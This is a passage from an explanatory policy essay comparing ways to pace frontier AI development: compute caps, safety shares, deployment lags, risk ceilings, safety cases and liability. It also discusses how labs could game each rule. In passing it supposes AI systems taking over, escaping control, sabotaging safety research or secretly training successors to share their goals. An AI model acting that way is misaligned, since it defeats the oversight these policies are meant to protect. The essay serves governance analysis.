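By a rough estimate from Gan's equations, this would extend the 18 months to about 28 and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 19%. But customers would lose more than ten times as much service as the 11.5% limit allows, because they would wait ten months longer for the finished system. The plan looks good if delay does little harm compared with the danger, but Gan's regulator isn't free to make that choice.

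The same calculation supports the project's own criticism that a constant share adds most of its extra time at low capability levels. In Gan's equations, about eight of the ten extra months pass before the lab has covered the first quarter of the distance to the endpoint. During those months the slowed lab is waiting for compute. As its total compute grows, it moves through the later levels almost as quickly as it would have at full speed.

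Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap alone, limiting capability research to 15% of compute from January 2027, would delay the period of rapid, AI-driven progress by about a year. They say this is most likely not enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, and they want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable, such as an international treaty.

These estimates depend on how much research slows when compute is scarce. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

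software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Halving compute alone slows progress by 27% in this model, close to the 29% in Gan's. But when AI systems do the labour, they also run on research chips. A cap that halved both compute and labour would halve progress, a larger slowdown than Gan's square root implies. METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI, but Tadepalli puts AI's contribution below half after accounting for growth in research compute, and argues that this favours rules that restrict such compute.

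### Other things to limit

A regulator could avoid shares altogether and limit something else, but each alternative depends on a measurement that a lab could try to influence.

| Limit | What someone has to establish | How a lab could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Required share | What each GPU-hour was for | Relabel, pad or change the total |
| Only older models may help with AI research | Which model did the work, and when its training finished | Run a newer model on hidden compute, or describe its work as testing |
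| Ceiling on assessed risk | How likely outside assessors think a catastrophe is | Press the assessors for lower estimates |
| Safety case | Whether the lab's argument that a model is safe convinces auditors | Produce a long, confusing argument under time pressure |
| Liability | What harm the lab caused | Take risks larger than it could ever pay for |

The AI Futures Project suggests a rule that would let labs use an AI for research only if its training finished at least nine months earlier. Compared with compute minimums, this would allow faster progress at low capability levels and slow it more at high ones, where the project thinks slowing down is most valuable. It would also delay when an AI could sabotage safety research or secretly train its successor to share its goals. People who doubt that AI will speed up AI research have less reason to object, because if they are right, the rule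 would have little effect.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes a shorter wait in more detail. The lab would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model, then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. The wait wouldn't stop the lab from training the model further. If it did, the lab would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. The rule would cover only models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so a lab might understate a new model's abilities. annawang would penalise a lab that wrongly claimed an exemption.

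Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve the next one, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Its chief executive proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Both waits give testers time to find problems, but they would slow development much less than a nine-month lag.

A lag still requires accounting for compute because, as Lifland points out, a lab could use unmonitored compute to break almost any such limit. But an auditor can more easily check whether a new model helped with a research project, which is a matter of fact, than whether the project was safety research, which is often a matter of opinion. Exempting safety research would bring back the harder question, and the AI Futures Project would drop the exemption if it made the rule too easy to game.

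In the long run, the AI Futures Project would prefer a ceiling on each company's assessed risk, for example 1% a month. A lab would gain nothing directly by relabelling other work as safety, because no category of work earns credit. It would also benefit from safety measures that a compute share ignores, such as choosing a less efficient design that is easier to monitor. But the project warns that such a ceiling might not encourage long-term safety research, which does little to reduce next month's risk.

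Under a safety-case rule, a company can deploy a model only after convincing auditors that it will not cause harm or escape control. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a dangerously capable model. Under strong pressure to continue, auditors would probably approve weak arguments, and companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Blocking deployment also does not stop thieves from stealing a model or the methods behind it.

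As a stopgap, Westover would accept a six-month lag, or a limit on research compute equal to 10% of total compute spending at the end of 2026. Because that limit is based on a past total, a lab can't raise it by adding idle chips, and it gets stricter as spending grows.

Legal liability, which the academics who proposed the one-third minimum also wanted, doesn't require anyone to define safety research, and labs gain nothing by padding their safety budgets. But it works badly for the largest risks, because a lab can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the lab's expected loss is only $10 billion. The lab could reduce that further by putting the risky work in a subsidiary with few assets. The AI Futures Project makes a related point that risks must be assessed in advance, because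 evaluating them afterward is useless when a single failure is irreversible.

### Caps or lags?

In November 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argued for controlling the pace of AI by blocking labs from using new models internally rather than by reallocating compute. He mostly had in mind a system in which risk assessments would determine when a lab could start using a model. Such a rule targets the step that worries people most, when a new and poorly understood system begins to help build the next one. A percentage cap allows that step as long as the lab stays within the cap.

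Lifland and Dean (posting on LessWrong as elifland and romeo) replied in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026). They compared the two policies without the risk assessments and judged caps about as good as lags or slightly better. A cap slows a lab immediately, while a lag has more of its effect later and changes how labs build their systems. Politics aside, they would combine the two. They think the difference is small enough that advocates should push for whichever is significantly more feasible. They also say they may well change their minds.

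The combination would also be harder to game. A lab that relabelled capability research to get around the cap would still have to do that research with older models. If it secretly used a new model, the cap would limit how much compute it could openly give that model for research.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects politicians to become alarmed by the speed of progress fairly soon, and to take a blunt measure, such as shutting down a lab, if nobody has prepared a better option. Limits on inputs like compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to. They also suit people who otherwise want fast progress, since a company can present a shift from research to customers as a decision to build better products. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has suggested that his company might make that shift.

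Leicht also considers such limits fairly easy to game, and would combine them in sequence with safety standards and a limit on the speed of progress. The political appeal he describes is strongest for a minimum share for customers or a cap on research. A safety floor would probably have less industry support, because it would make companies devote resources to something they can't sell.

### Adding a lab that games the rule

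None of these models simulates a lab that games its share. In Gan's model, the regulator can see how the lab uses its compute and enforce the split, and the lab has no aims of its own. The relabelling table above sets the amount of cheating in advance, whereas a real lab would choose how much to cheat.

To simulate that choice, an economist would first have to specify what the lab maximises, such as revenue from customers plus the value of staying ahead of rivals. The model would need separate figures for the share the lab reports and the share it uses for safety. The lab would also need to be able to move customers to a partner or run experiments on more chips than they need, at a realistic cost. Auditors would sometimes miss cheating and sometimes flag labs that had complied, and the lab would weigh the expected penalty against the gain from cheating. With several labs, each one's choice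 would depend on how much it expected the others to cheat.

Economists already know how to build most of this, as the Chinese tax study shows, but there are too few labs to estimate relabelling in the same way. Besides audited compute reports, the most useful data would come from a trial in which two teams of auditors independently classify the same projects. Their disagreements would give a first estimate of how much a lab could relabel without obviously lying.
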